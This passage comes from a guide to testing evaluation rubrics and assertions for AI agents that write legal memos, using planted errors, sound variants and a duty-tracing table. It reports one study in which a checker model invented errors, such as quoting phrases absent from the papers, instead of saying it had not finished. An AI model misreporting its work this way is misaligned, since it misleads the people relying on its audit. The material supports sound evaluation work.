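The third error is dangerous because the client would wait for the customer to act, and would breach the agreement. The memo still passes both assertions about notice, since it lists clause 12.1 and gives 29 January 2027 as the last day for notice. The firm needs another assertion to check that the memo states that the client must give the notice. The fifth error goes undetected because assertion 1 looks up only clauses in the agreement, not statutes.

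A test suite can also miss an error that one of its assertions covers. In the invented calibration, the firm's judge passed 12 of 40 faulty memos on the criterion about immediate termination. The developer should therefore plant each error in several memos and separate the misses that need a new assertion from those that need a better checker.

Planting errors in the contract, rather than the memo, tests whether the agent notices them. Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) did this with more than 7,500 contracts in *Better Call CLAUSE*. They added vague wording, removed necessary terms, used defined terms inconsistently, broke the contract's structure or cross-references, and inserted contradictions. Each kind of flaw has one version that conflicts with another part of the contract and one that conflicts with the law. After planting a flaw, the developer has to update the answer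 key, because a good memo should now point it out.

### Errors that leave the score unchanged

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted single errors in answers to medical questions and scored them with the rubrics of three benchmarks, including HealthBench. They used 13 types of error, such as a wrong dose, a missed warning or an invented study. One edited answer about a child's ear infection suggested aspirin instead of acetaminophen or ibuprofen. In children, aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare but serious illness.

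Across more than 6,000 pairs of answers, both versions most often got the same score. The researchers gave a rubric one point for each pair in which the original scored higher and half a point for each tie, then took the average. An average of 0.5 is no better than chance. HealthBench did best, with 0.599. HealthBench Professional was close to chance, probably in part because it has about two criteria per question, compared with HealthBench's eleven.

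The rubrics missed errors that could affect patient care. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, examined 117 of the pairs. In 80% of their verdicts, they judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. They judged this in every verdict on wrong doses and wrong thresholds, which were among the errors the rubrics detected least well. On HealthBench, the rubrics scored the original higher in most pairs for only 3 of the 13 types of error.

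Rubrics worked best when a criterion included the specific fact that the error changed. Adding a criterion for each type of error also helped. One of these criteria caught 91% of invented studies, but it also flagged real studies as invented, especially recent ones the judge didn't recognize.

Farrow and colleagues then tried a program that splits an answer into claims and looks for evidence on each one. In 380 pairs that the rubric had scored equally, the program flagged the planted error about 78% of the time. It also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Nobody checked whether those claims were true, so some of the flags may have been correct. For a firm, this kind of check seems better suited to choosing passages for an expert to read than to rejecting work automatically.

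### Using missed errors to repair a rubric

*Mubric* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns the method into an automatic repair process. One model plants errors in a good answer, and if the rubric barely lowers the score, another model rewrites the rubric. In one test, a tahini recipe was edited to claim falsely that toasting sesame seeds removes all their oil, and it still scored 100. After the repair added a criterion about false claims, it scored 87.5. Another answer estimated how many words people speak each day. The model changed the result of 130 × 60 from 7,800 to 78,000, but the original rubric still gave the answer 100 because the final total was right.

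Over 703 tasks, the repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 57% of the time, versus 50% for the best rival method. Ties must have counted as wrong, since one method scored only 34%. In a smaller comparison with one judge model, the original rubrics scored 47.9% and the repaired ones 51.8%. Rewriting the rubrics without planted errors lowered the score to 45.4%, so the errors seem to have supplied information that editing alone couldn't.

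The source of the errors also mattered. Yang and colleagues based theirs on faults in 1,000 real answers, and the score fell to 44.2% when a model made up the faults for each task instead. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), a benchmark of financial documents, also starts from errors that experts have seen in practice, such as conflicting clauses in contracts and wrong units in research reports. A law firm could use the corrections its partners have made to junior lawyers' memos.

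*Mubric* keeps a repair if the repaired rubric catches more of the errors that prompted the change. This doesn't show whether the rubric catches other errors, so the firm should also test it on new ones.

### Counting catches and false alarms

*RubricsTree* (2026), a system for evaluating health agents, defines the detection rate as the share of damaged items that score lower than their undamaged versions. This rate is easy to calculate but too lenient for critical errors. A memo with the wrong notice date might score 94% instead of 95%, which counts as a detection, and still go to the client. The firm should count a planted error as caught only if the assertion meant to catch it fails.

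The developer also needs sound variants, which are changes that leave the memo correct, such as writing the date as 29/01/2027, reordering the table rows, or calling the refund "repayment of fees paid in advance". Any assertion that fails on one of these has produced a false fail.

If a test suite has only flawed variants, a checker that rejects everything gets a perfect score. In *CLAUSE*, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged at least 90% of the flawed contracts from one collection, but only about half of the contracts it flagged had a planted flaw. The model is old, and current ones may do much better, but a firm can't tell whether its own checker flags sound work without testing it on some.

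A checker can also invent errors. Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find errors they had planted in academic papers. It found 50% of them when it read one paper at a time and 2.8% when it read a large batch. It listed phrases that weren't in any of the papers, such as "telepathic squirrel", instead of reporting that it hadn't finished. These results are further reasons to give a judge one memo per call and have it quote its evidence.

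### The deadline nobody asked about

A developer can only plant errors that somebody has thought of. A tax case in *DAYJOB* (2026), Surge AI's benchmark of professional assignments, shows why this matters. Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. US homeowners can exclude up to $250,000 of profit from tax if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. Both dates qualify, but a sale after August 2027 would not.

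Sales often take longer than planned, so a good adviser would mention the August deadline. OpenAI's Astra left it out in all five attempts, and Anthropic's Opus included it in all five. Astra's answer about the two dates was correct, so it could have passed every assertion if the developer had written them only from Anna's question.

An answer that omits the deadline may pass even if the rubric includes it. An attempt at one of the 50 tax assignments passes if it meets at least 95% of the criteria. If there are 20 or more criteria and they count equally, an answer can omit the deadline and still pass by meeting all the others. The overall standard is still demanding, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed on only 10.8% of its attempts. But an omission that could cost a client the tax break should be enough to fail the answer.

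Automatic fact-checking won't find an omission either, because there is no claim to look up. Farrow and colleagues left omissions out of their fact-checking test.

Comparing agents' answers is a quick way to look for duties missing from the assertions. If Opus mentions a deadline every time and Astra never does, the developer can ask a tax adviser whether a good answer has to include it. The adviser should also read the client's records before seeing the list of assertions. In another of Surge AI's assignments, a company believes it operates only in Alabama, but a log of its work crews shows jobs in five states, so an adviser who read only the client's question would miss the other states' tax rules.

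The Harrow memo has a similar omission. Its notice deadline of 29 January depends on the sale taking place on 1 March and would move if the owners brought the sale forward. None of the twelve assertions requires the memo to say so.

### Tracing each duty

The developer can record all this in a table with one row per duty. These results are invented, with each error planted in ten memos:

| Duty | Assertion | Test case | Planted error | Result and next step |
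|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the last day for notice | The table gives 29 January 2027 | Harrow buys 40% | Change the date to 1 March | Caught in all ten, so keep the check |
| Warn that the customer may be able to terminate immediately | The memo gives the warning | Harrow sells route-planning software | Delete the warning | Missed in three, so have a lawyer check this |
| Say who must give notice | None | Harrow buys 40% | Name the customer | Missed in all ten, so write an assertion |
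| Report no triggered clauses when the buyer stays below the threshold | The table is empty | None | Not tried | Add a case in which Harrow buys 25% |
| Rely only on law that is in force | None | Harrow buys 40% | Cite a repealed statute | Missed in all ten, so add a lookup of statutes |
| Say that the notice deadline moves with the sale date | None | None | Not tried | Found by a lawyer, so write an assertion and add a case with an uncertain sale date |
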